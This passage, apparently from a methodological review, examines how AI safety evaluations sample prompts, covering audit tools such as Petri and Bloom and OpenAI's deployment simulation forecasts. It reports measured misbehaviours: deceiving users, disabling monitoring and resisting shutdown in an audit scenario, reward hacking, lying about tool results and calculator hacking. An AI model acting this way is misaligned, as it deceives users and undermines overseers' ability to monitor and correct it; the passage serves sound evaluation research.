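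These corrections need a reasonable number of groups. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which tests the cultural values that models express, cites a common minimum of about 50. With fewer groups, the clustered standard error tends to be too small, so even 3.4 points may be too low for 20 scenarios. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a correction for small samples. If all the prompts come from one instruction to a prompt-writing model, however, they form a single group, and no correction helps because the data contain no information about how the rate would change under another instruction.

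### Variation in wording

An evaluator with a fixed list of questions must still choose how to phrase them. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which small changes to a prompt's format changed a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, though that figure is an extreme from older open models. The paper's own method, PromptEval, estimates how a score varies over a large pool of prompt templates, the standard wordings into which an evaluator inserts each question.

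Testing every question in every template would take a lot of computation, so PromptEval tests a small, balanced selection of question-template pairs. It then fits a model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the template's quality minus the question's difficulty, and uses the model to predict the results for the untested pairs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it could estimate the distribution of scores over 100 templates with as much computation as running the test twice. According to Didenko and colleagues' summary of the results, the best and worst templates differed by about 10% within a subject on average, while the ranking of models averaged over subjects hardly changed.

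Wording therefore adds another component to the variance. If a score has a standard deviation of three points across wordings, an evaluator who uses only one wording has an error of about three points from this source alone, however many questions they ask. Spreading the same questions over nine randomly chosen wordings would reduce that error to one point.

Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the 95th percentile of this distribution indicates what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and that the 5th is relevant to users who lack that skill. But their distribution gives every template in the pool equal weight. The 5th percentile of a hundred templates is informative about inexperienced users only if the templates resemble what such people type, in roughly the right proportions.

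### Testing exchangeability

In psychology, treating a chosen set of words as if it were the whole language is called the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a name Herbert Clark gave it in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his illustration. Two experimenters want to know whether people respond differently to nouns and verbs. Each randomly picks a few nouns and a few verbs, tests many people on them, and finds a statistically significant difference, but the two differences point in opposite directions. Both experimenters allowed for the variation between people but ignored the variation between words, so their results are good evidence about the words they tested but poor evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

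The superpopulation formula corrects this if the tested prompts are exchangeable with those left out. Clark's experimenters picked their words at random, but an evaluator using hand-written prompts has to judge whether the tested prompts differ from the rest in ways that affect the model's performance. *Can We Count on LLMs?* gives a reason to distrust such judgements. Changes to a task that make no difference to people can still change how well a language model performs.

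The evaluator can test part of the assumption by asking a second team to write 100 prompts from the same description. Suppose 24 of those prompts elicit deception half the time and the rest never do, which gives a rate of 12%. The seven-point gap between the two sets is about 2.5 times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. The result depends on who wrote the prompts, and the evaluator has sampled only two teams. If the two rates had agreed, that would have supported generalising to other teams given the same description, but it would not have shown that either set resembles what users send.

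*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder case, because its designers selected prompts for the behaviour they measured. It studies assistants that store facts about a user and bring them into later conversations where they don't belong. A language model wrote sets of stored memories with a query for each, and a search procedure repeatedly modified the ones that made three target models fail. The researchers then tried the top results on three other models, and people checked every sample for realism. A sample counted as a failure if any of three replies showed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 40% of the 200 samples about irrelevant memories, with a 95% interval from 33% to 46.5%.

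That interval is about as wide as one would get from 200 independent draws, so it could describe further samples from the same search, but not ordinary conversations. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped the memories among the samples, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. This shows that the stored memories cause the failures, as they intended, but also how much the rate depends on the pairings the search selected. The swapped rates don't estimate real use either, because real users don't pair their memories and questions at random. Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that these results partly reflect the difficulty of the benchmark, but they also write that their samples on sycophancy, where a model defers to the user's stored beliefs, approximate the risk in deployment. Having realistic samples doesn't establish this, because a realistic conversation can still be rare.

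Error bars can be hard to interpret even when nobody deliberately selected the prompts. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems available, which they admit amounts to a census of one period. They therefore call the superpopulation reading "an idealisation" and report the fixed-set figures alongside it.

### The island in the river

*Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials* (Cornfield and Tukey, 1956) derives formulas for experiments in which several factors vary, such as the person tested and the word shown. Its assumptions concern only how the experimenter selected the levels of each factor, so the responses can follow any pattern. Neyman found the same strength in random sampling of a population.

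The two statisticians also described what such formulas leave out. They compared inference to crossing a river by way of an island, where statistics covers the distance from the near bank to the island and knowledge of the subject has to cover the rest. A geneticist who experiments on one strain of fruit fly gets statistical conclusions about that strain. The geneticist will usually extend them to the species or to other insects, often sensibly, but this relies on what biologists know about flies.

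For the deception test, the standard error of 1.6 points describes how precisely the test estimates the rate of deception across all the prompts that the same people would have written under the same instructions. The evaluator might instead want to know the rate in next month's conversations with a chatbot. To apply the result to them, the evaluator needs to argue that the situations that trigger deception in the test also occur in those conversations, and about as often. If such situations make up 1% of real conversations instead of 10%, as in the test, and nothing else triggers deception, the real rate is 0.5%. The interval from 1.9% to 8.1% does not include that rate, and a larger test of the same kind would give a narrower interval that still excludes it.

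Leaving out the longer error bar would probably mislead readers more than including it, even though they will mistake it for a measure of how far the result could be from real use. Readers who see a bare 5% beside another model's 7% will conclude that the first model is safer, even though new prompts of the same kind might reverse the order. If a difference doesn't hold up for similar prompts, there is no need to argue about whether it extends to real use. Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard once they allowed for the choice of problems. In a re-analysis of another public comparison with *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant.

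Comparing two models also takes less data than estimating each model's rate separately. Miller recommends giving both models the same prompts and analysing the difference on each one, which removes noise that the models share. If the two models' results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with separate sets of prompts. The comparison does not settle which model is safer in use, because a different mix of situations can reverse their order.

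An evaluator can avoid most of the confusion by naming the population beside each margin. In the example, the evaluator could report "5%, plus or minus 1 point for these 100 prompts, and plus or minus 3 points for other prompts written in the same way." Neither margin includes mistakes by the grader. An evaluator who also wants to make a claim about the chatbot's users should argue for it separately, so that a reader who knows those users can dispute it.

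## How are populations sampled when nobody can list them, and do those methods work for prompts?

Many countries have no register of households, and no country has a list of people who inject drugs. Survey researchers still sample such groups at random by using a procedure in place of the list. They calculate each person's inclusion probability from how the procedure ran and what the person tells them. Some of these procedures have a partial counterpart for prompts, but evaluators more often have a language model write the prompts.

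### Places, telephone numbers and venues

*Area sampling* starts from a map. Suppose a surveyor draws 100 areas from a country of 3 million households, with chances proportional to each area's household count in the last census. An area with 300 households has a chance of 100 × 300/3,000,000, or 1%. Interviewers walk its streets, list every dwelling, draw 15 at random and pick one adult in each. For someone who lives with one other adult, the inclusion probability is

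$$0.01 \times \frac{15}{300} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.00025.$$

If the interviewers find 450 dwellings, the middle factor becomes 15/450 and the surveyor still knows the product, so an outdated census does little harm. The problem is usually the interviewers' own list, because they overlook basement flats and converted garages, and people who sleep rough have no chance of selection.

For prompts, an evaluator could use tasks, user groups or tools in place of areas. They might draw 40 occupations from an official classification, with chances proportional to the number of workers in each. If nursing is drawn, they could recruit nurses at random, have them use the model for a week, and sample from the prompts those nurses send. Each prompt would then have a known chance of being included, at least for nurses who agree to take part. If the evaluator invents twenty nursing prompts instead, the chance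 of including any real nursing prompt is unknown. Drawing the occupations at random is still useful, because it stops the evaluator from testing only the jobs they think of.

*Random-digit dialling* uses the set of possible telephone numbers as its sampling frame. If software dials 10,000 of 100 million possible numbers at random, each number has a 0.0001 chance of being dialled. A second line doubles a household's chance, but the interviewer picks only one adult at random, so someone in a home with two lines and four adults has a chance of 0.0001 × 2/4. The interviewer asks how many lines and adults the home has. The method fails mainly because people don't answer. Response rates now routinely fall below 10% even in the most respected telephone surveys, according to Simmons and Hare.

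Random dialling works because telephone numbers are short and a fair share of them belong to somebody. The equivalent for prompts is to draw random strings of tokens, but nearly all of them would be gibberish. Even when a string is a well-formed prompt, an evaluator can't tell whether anyone will ever send it, whereas a caller finds out at once whether a number is in use.

*Time-location sampling* suits groups that gather in known places, such as the customers of gay bars. Researchers list every combination of venue and evening, draw some at random, and interview, say, every tenth person who comes in. If they draw 30 of 600 venue-evenings, each visit has a 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 chance of leading to an interview. Someone who goes out on eight of those 600 has a chance of about 0.04, so researchers ask people how often they go and give frequent visitors less weight. People misremember how often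 they go, but a more serious problem is that the method can't reach those who never go to the venues.

This method transfers to prompts better than the others. A company could list the 720 hours of next month, draw 36 of them, and grade one in every hundred conversations that start in those hours. Every conversation on its service that month would then have an inclusion probability of 0.0005, set before anyone wrote it. But the sample covers only that company's service, and the company can't collect it until users have the model, which is too late to help decide whether to release it.

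### Recruitment chains

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced *respondent-driven sampling* in 1997 to sample groups whose members avoid researchers. As *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2009) describes, researchers start with a convenience sample, give each person a few coupons to pass on, and usually pay them for every acquaintance who joins. The recruits receive coupons too. People who know many others in the group are more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers ask participants for their *degree*, the number of members they know.

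To see how a degree becomes an inclusion probability, suppose that acquaintance is always mutual and that each participant passes one coupon to a randomly chosen contact. Let $d_i$ be the degree of person $i$ and $L$ the sum of all degrees. If the current participant is person $i$ with probability $d_i/L$, the next is person $j$ with probability

$$\sum_{i \text{ knows } j} \frac{d_i}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{d_i} = \frac{d_j}{L},$$

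because the sum has $d_j$ terms of $1/L$ each. The probabilities therefore stay the same from one recruit to the next. In a connected network, a long enough chain approaches them whoever it started with. Researchers can then weight each person by the inverse of their degree:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} y_i/d_i}{\sum_{i \in S} 1/d_i}.$$

For example, suppose 60 participants report 20 contacts each, and 30 of them have HIV. Another 40 report 5 contacts each, and 8 of them have HIV. The raw share is 38%. The weighted estimate is (1.5 + 1.6)/(3 + 8), or 28%.

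This is Horvitz and Thompson's weighting again, but here the inclusion probabilities depend on a list of assumptions, as *On the impossibility of constructing good population mean estimators* (2012) explains. *The Sensitivity of Respondent-driven Sampling Method* (2010) describes the assumptions as hard to meet. They include that people can join more than once, that each recruits exactly one other, and that they report their degree accurately. The last is probably the least likely to hold, since few people can say how many drug users they know. *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (2010) drops the assumption that people can join more than once, but its estimator requires the size of the hidden population, which researchers seldom know. *The graphical structure of respondent-driven sampling* (2014) argues against calculating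 inclusion probabilities from degree alone, because in a sample of $n$ people, anyone more than $n$ links from every starting participant has no chance of being included, however many friends they have.

Evaluators build similar chains when they have a language model rewrite a few prompts, then rewrite the results, and so on. A drug user can at least guess how many people might have handed them a coupon, but nobody can count the prompts that the model might have turned into a given prompt. The links also often run one way, because a model told to add detail will not turn the long version back into the short one. Even if those counts were known, weighting by them would make every prompt count equally. That is right for people but not for prompts, because users send some prompts far more often than others.

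The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm makes a chain settle into any chosen distribution by randomly rejecting some of its steps. To decide how often to reject a step from one prompt to another, the evaluator would need to know how much more often users send one than the other.

### Prompt generators as frames

The simplest *prompt generator* is a language model with a fixed instruction, such as "write a request that might tempt an assistant to deceive an office worker". With that instruction, the model generates each possible prompt $x$ with probability $G(x)$, so prompts sampled from it are a probability sample of what it writes.

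Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, every string has some chance of appearing, including every prompt that real users will send. If the evaluator knew the real prompt distribution $D$, they could correct the sample by weighting each prompt by $D(x)/G(x)$. The average over real use (the behaviour rate) would then be

$$R(D) = \sum_x G(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{G(x)}\,p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the elicitation probability. But they know only $G$. Many real prompts are also so improbable under $G$ that a million draws would not include one.

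A generator's output can stabilize without resembling what users send. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that when researchers query a model repeatedly with structured prompts, the peaks of the resulting distribution settle quickly, whatever the subject or model family. So if the mix of scenarios barely changes after the first few hundred draws, the evaluator has learned only what this generator tends to write.

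A *factor grid* gives the evaluator more control. They might list 10 topics, 5 user goals, 4 levels of pressure and 6 sets of tools, which makes 1,200 combinations, then draw 300 at random and have a model write a prompt for each. Every combination has an inclusion probability of 0.25, and the generator can't concentrate on a few topics. The evaluator can also see whether deception rises with pressure. If someone later finds out how common each combination is in real use, the evaluator can reweight the results without running the test again. Until then, the weights come from the grid, so about a quarter of the prompts put the model under the strongest pressure, however rare that is in real use. The generator still determines the wording and details within each combination.

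### Why a narrow interval leaves out real use

Let $\hat{R}$ be the share of deceptive replies in a test on $m$ generated prompts with one reply each. Its error as an estimate of the rate in real use has two parts:

$$\hat{R} - R(D) = \big[\hat{R} - R(G)\big] + \big[R(G) - R(D)\big].$$

The first bracket is the luck of the draw. It shrinks as $m$ grows, and it is all that the confidence interval measures. The second bracket is the gap between generated and real prompts:

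$$R(G) - R(D) = \sum_x \big[G(x) - D(x)\big]\,p(x).$$

This sum does not contain $m$, so further draws can't reduce it. The evaluator can't estimate it from the test either, because every prompt in the data came from $G$.

Suppose a model deceives users in 20% of replies when a deadline is close and never otherwise. Close deadlines appear in 30% of the generated prompts but only 10% of real ones, so the model deceives users in 6% of replies to generated prompts and 2% of replies in real use. If the estimate from generated prompts is exactly 6%, the approximate 95% intervals are as follows.

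| Generated prompts | 95% interval | Includes the real rate of 2%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3% to 10.7% | yes |
| 1,000 | 4.5% to 7.5% | no |
| 10,000 | 5.5% to 6.5% | no |

The smallest test's interval includes the real rate only because it is so wide. The tests could just as well underestimate the real rate, if users often do something that triggers deception but that the generator rarely writes.

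Since $p(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, the gap between the behaviour's rates under $G$ and $D$ can't exceed the share of the generator's probability that would have to move to other prompts to match $D$. If $G$ and $D$ overlapped by 95%, the rates could differ by at most five percentage points. That bound would be useful for a behaviour that occurs 40% of the time, but not for one that occurs 0.1% of the time. The evaluator can't measure the overlap without a sample of real prompts.

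Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) used such a sample in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. It came from WildChat, a public collection of chats. They extracted each user's goal and gave it to 24 language models, each of which played the user in a new conversation. They had a model describe how the real and simulated users behaved, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and compared the two groups' shares of each cluster using a measure that is zero when the shares match. For coding, two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator differed from the real users by 0.246, nearly nine times as much. The gaps were larger for writing tasks.

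These simulators were given real users' goals, so a generator that also invents the goals will probably produce less realistic conversations. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text, the simulated conversations looked close to the real ones. The gap appeared only when they compared behaviour, such as how users phrase things and react to replies, so a reader who finds generated chats convincing may be noticing only their surface. But a gap in user behaviour doesn't always bias estimates of the model's behaviour. If a model deceives polite and brusque users equally often, getting the share of brusque users wrong won't affect the estimated deception rate.

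The gap can grow as conversations get longer. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) defines a separate prompt distribution for each turn, model and evaluation method. A simulated user and a person may react differently to the same reply, so the distributions can differ by the third turn even if every conversation started with a real message.

### Disagreement between generators

An evaluator without real prompts can still detect errors by comparing several prompt generators. Suppose four teams each build a generator from the same description, test the same model on 10,000 prompts, and get deception rates of 2%, 3%, 6% and 9%. Each confidence interval extends at most about half a point either side, so chance can't explain the differences. At most one of the four rates can be correct for real use. The highest and lowest are seven points apart, so at least one of those two must be wrong by 3.5 points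 or more, whatever the real rate is.

If the four generators were a random sample of the generators that teams might build, the evaluator could treat each as a single observation. The mean is 5%, the standard error is 1.6 points, and with only four observations the 95% interval runs from about 0% to 10%. This is a much more realistic estimate of the uncertainty than half a point, but it still describes the average generator. All four might share a fault, such as making every user patient and articulate, which wouldn't show up as disagreement between them.

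Generators seem likely to share faults. When Mehri and colleagues compared their simulators with one another, most behaved alike, so three generators that agree may provide little more evidence than one. A mix of simulators that behaved differently matched real users more closely than either did alone, so evaluators should choose generators that behave differently. Using models from different companies does not guarantee that they will.

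Evaluators often choose a generator for other reasons. *CuBEs* (2026), which tests how models behave in different cultural settings, compared seven models in the role of the user by how much of the target behaviour they drew out, and chose one that scored close to the best at the lowest cost. Choosing a generator this way makes sense for finding failures, but it selects for a high rate of the target behaviour.

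### Automated behavioural audits

Several AI developers and institutes now use generators in *automated behavioural audits*, in which one language model tests another. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool of this kind. An *auditor* model tests a *target* model by playing the user, writing the system prompt and making up tool results. A *judge* model then grades the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deception of the user. The auditor works from a *seed instruction*, a short description of a scenario. In one seed, a hospital administrator asks for help with a patient's case. The files include a memo revealing that administrators will shut down AI systems that prefer expensive treatments, and the target can switch off the administrators' monitoring.

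People wrote the original 111 seeds because current models are good at producing variations but poor at inventing realistic scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more and describes how to write them. The writers list as many behaviours and situations as they can, including ones that may matter only for future models. They then draft seeds and drop those that seem redundant or "unlikely to produce informative signal". They advise trying drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and revising the drafts after reading the transcripts. This is a sensible way to find problems, but as a sampling design it is purposive selection, partly guided by the outcome.

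Anthropic acknowledges that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly elicit the behaviour, "which is largely arbitrary", and says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. For example, if 20 of the 111 original seeds give a model a reason to resist shutdown, and it resists in half of them, the rate is 10 in 111, or 9.0%. If the 70 new seeds are about other things, the rate falls to 10 in 181, or 5.5%, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic publishes 95% intervals for these scores. With two auditors and three judges, the 181 seeds produce 1,086 scores per model, but these cover only 181 scenarios.

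*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that starts from a description of one behaviour and also has a model write the scenarios. In one setting, it writes ten scenarios and four variations of each, for fifty in total. Its main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that the judge scores at 7 or above. The paper describes this as quantifying how often a behaviour occurs, but adds that nobody knows the true prevalence, so the rate can't be checked against it. Because a conversation continues until the auditor succeeds or runs out of turns, the elicitation rate is closer to a persistent tester's success rate than to the chance that the behaviour appears in an ordinary conversation.

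Gupta and colleagues generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. The standard deviations across the three sets are mostly small, so the same generator gives similar results when rerun. Changing the generator had larger effects. When they asked for political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. In another test, four models used the same scenarios to talk to a target instructed to grow ever more cheerful. The target scored only about one point higher than a normal model when GPT-5 was the tester, but about six points higher with the other testers.

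Bloom was also tested on models instructed to behave in ten odd ways, to check that it responds to the behaviours it is meant to measure. For nine of the ten behaviours, it scored the instructed models clearly higher than the same models without the instructions. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. This is good evidence that a higher score means more of the behaviour, but it doesn't show how often a model with a given score would behave that way in real use.

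A later version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, comes closer to a factor grid. A user can ask for five scenarios and two variations of each, such as added emotional pressure or a trivial change of name, for a total of 15. The test includes the original scenarios, so the user can see how much the pressure changes the target's behaviour. This comparison works like an experiment, so the scenarios don't need to be representative.

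*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested how far Petri's scores depend on what the auditor is given. The researchers paired two auditors with two targets on coding tasks and ran each combination 20 times. One behaviour they scored was reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible tasks. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs were already at the bottom of the scale. Giving the auditor records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Showing the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of that rise.

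The targets were the same throughout, so the changes came from the generator. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions, and the records made no difference when reward hacking was framed differently. The effect is therefore hard to predict and correct for. In the two pairs where the scores fell, the judges rated the scenarios as more realistic with the codebase, so the lower scores might be closer to what real coding sessions would produce.

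The auditors' writing also differs from that of real users. Anthropic compared a sample of the auditors' messages with a large collection of human chats and found that the auditors asked 5.8 times as many questions per message and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Petri's third version was released in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the tool to the non-profit Meridian Labs. It has an add-on called Dish that runs tests with a real product's system prompt and surrounding software. These replace part of the generated context, but the auditor still plays the user.

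Some researchers now draw seeds at random. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started with the 181 seeds of Petri 2.0, removed 32 that were unsuitable for the experiment, and randomly sampled 50 of the remaining 149. Each of the 149 had an inclusion probability of about a third, so the results generalise to that list, but the list still consists of situations its writers found worth testing.

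Meridian Labs' current guidance, *Interpreting Results*, tells users to look at differences between runs instead of absolute scores, and to give the judge the same instructions in the runs they compare. Developers' own reports often follow this pattern. In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its internal audit. The audit uses about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to the third-party summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*. Anthropic's claim compares several models on the same scenarios, but doesn't give the rate at which Opus 5 misbehaves with its users.

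## Can logs of real use serve as the missing list?

A company that runs a chatbot stores the conversations, so it can sample past traffic directly, whereas an evaluator using a prompt generator has to guess how the generated prompts compare with the ones users send. A complete log is a sampling frame for past traffic. Software can number the entries and draw from them with any probabilities the company chooses, so Horvitz and Thompson's weights apply.

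The estimand is then a fixed number, such as the share of September's conversations in which the model deceived a user. As Kawano and colleagues note, this reading needs no assumption about a superpopulation, so it still makes sense when the users and the system change. But someone deciding whether to release a new model needs to know about future conversations and the new model's replies, which the logs don't contain.

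### Pinterest's daily estimates

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has sampled its log every day for over a year to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. Most of what it measures isn't a chatbot's output, but the sampling problem is the same. The log is enormous, violations are rare, and each label costs money. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define a day's prevalence as the share of views that went to violating posts. If post $j$ had $C_j$ views, and $Y_j$ is 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, the prevalence is

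$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}.$$

A random sample of views would contain very few violations. Pinterest already has models that give each post a risk score $s_j$, so it makes a post's chance of selection roughly proportional to its views times its score. If $p_i$ is the chance that a single draw picks post $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} C_i Y_i/p_i}{\sum_{i \in S} C_i/p_i}.$$

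When $p_i$ is proportional to $C_i s_i$, the views cancel and each draw counts as $1/s_i$. Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 draws have a score of 0.5, and 400 of those break the rule. The other 6,000 have a score of 0.05, and 3 of them break it. The raw share is 4.03%. The weighted estimate is

$$\frac{400 \times 2 + 3 \times 20}{4{,}000 \times 2 + 6{,}000 \times 20} = \frac{860}{128{,}000} = 0.67\%.$$

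The estimate's standard error is about 0.04 percentage points. Ten thousand views drawn with equal chances would give about 0.08, so sampling that way would take nearly four times as many labels to reach the same precision. A poor risk score would widen the interval without biasing the estimate. The three violations that the score missed make up 7% of the estimate but about 40% of its variance. Dobi and colleagues also warn that a few heavily weighted posts can move a day's figure.

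The design fails if any post has no chance of selection. Pinterest therefore adds a small constant to every score and assigns the day's median score to new posts that don't have one yet. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which audits the labels that language models give to online comments, uses a stronger safeguard: it draws a fixed share of each batch uniformly at random. If that share is a fifth, the variance can't be more than about five times what uniform sampling would give, however bad the score is.

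In Pinterest's production data, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone. In Dobi and colleagues' examples, a language model labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each policy. The model must pass a test against policy specialists' labels before a metric goes live, and people recheck a random sample of its labels afterwards. With these numbers, Pinterest can detect a change of about 5% to 6.5% in a policy's weekly average, under favourable assumptions. Outsiders can't check the levels of violations because Pinterest keeps them confidential.

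For many policies, Dobi and colleagues attribute more of the day-to-day change in the figures to ambiguous cases and shifts in what people post about than to sampling error. Collecting more labels would therefore help little.

The same sample can give estimates for one country or one part of the site, but small groups contain few labels. To address this, Kawano and colleagues pull each group's noisy estimate towards a prediction based on all the groups. They tested this on the users' ratings in PRISM, with 63 combinations of model and conversation type as the groups. For the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates, intervals averaged 15 points on a scale of 1 to 100 with weighting alone, and 7 points with their best method. The shorter intervals rely on a model of how the groups are related.

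Companies also search their logs for problems without trying to estimate a rate. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used OpenAI's reasoning models to look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. This is a good way to find failures, but it can miss conversations in which users get the dangerous instructions they asked for, because those users have no reason to be upset. If OpenAI also gave the remaining conversations a small, known chance of review, a falling mood could serve as a risk score like Pinterest's.

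### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Pinterest measures what people have already seen. OpenAI forecasts a model's behavior before release by giving it the contexts from an older model's log, a method called *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in five steps.

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete what follows.
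2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

Let $D_{\text{old}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$ be the prompt distributions before and after release, and let $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the old and new models' elicitation probabilities for prompt $x$.

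| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Old model's rate in real use | $\sum_x D_{\text{old}}(x)\,p_{\text{old}}(x)$ |
| Forecast from a perfect replay | $\sum_x D_{\text{old}}(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)$ |
| New model's rate in real use | $\sum_x D_{\text{new}}(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)$ |

The replay runs a new model on old traffic. It samples messages rather than conversations, so long conversations count more. It covers only one reply, because the user's next message would depend on what the new model had just written. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. Models identify the replayed contexts as tests about as rarely as they do real traffic, which is an advantage over hand-written tests.

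The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were about content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were about conduct, such as lying about a tool's results. GPT-5 graded the replies.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the held-out production results the next day, so the results couldn't have influenced those forecasts, but the final method didn't exist before the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the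 work, calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the update.

After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found two errors in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. Correcting them made their method look worse in both cases, and they report the corrected analysis.

### The forecasts against what happened

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One is the testing on difficult prompts that OpenAI includes in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. These are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The other assumes that every rate will stay the same as under the previous model.

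Difficult prompts were available for nine of the content categories. Over three releases, the real rate in those categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they elicited no violations from any model, which produced ties that the researchers counted as wrong. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

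Forecasting the rate itself was harder. The table gives six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
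| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. But the simulation also predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from the previous rate.

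Across all three releases and 20 categories, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast of no change would also correlate strongly with the real rates, because some behaviours are much more common than others under every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the previous model's rates.

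The main pre-registered test compared the same two forecasts by the probability each gave the observed counts, averaged over the 20 categories. It showed no overall gain from the simulation (one-sided p = 0.66). The simulation's errors in predicting fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success in predicting lies about tools. The simulation did better than the difficult prompts on this measure (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat that comparison as confirmatory, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the results.

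They defend the simulation by pointing to the categories that changed most. The simulation came closer to the real rate than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation because it selects only categories where a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor. Large changes do matter most for a release decision, but the developer doesn't know before the release which categories will change that much.

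The evidence therefore better supports using the simulation to warn of a change in behaviour than to measure its rate. The forecast for lying about tools would have given a developer good reason to investigate before releasing GPT-5.4, but the one for calculator hacking would have been falsely reassuring. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5 and says the largest errors can be roughly ten times as big. It also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

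### Unrealistic replay and changed traffic

A forecast can miss because users sent different messages after the release, or because the model behaves differently in the replay than in the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be GPT-5.4's rate when replayed on GPT-5.2's traffic, and $r(5.4)$ its real rate. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

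The first factor on the right measures the effect of changed traffic, since the model and the replay software are the same. The second measures the effect of unrealistic replay, since the traffic is the same. The two effects can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that either was small.

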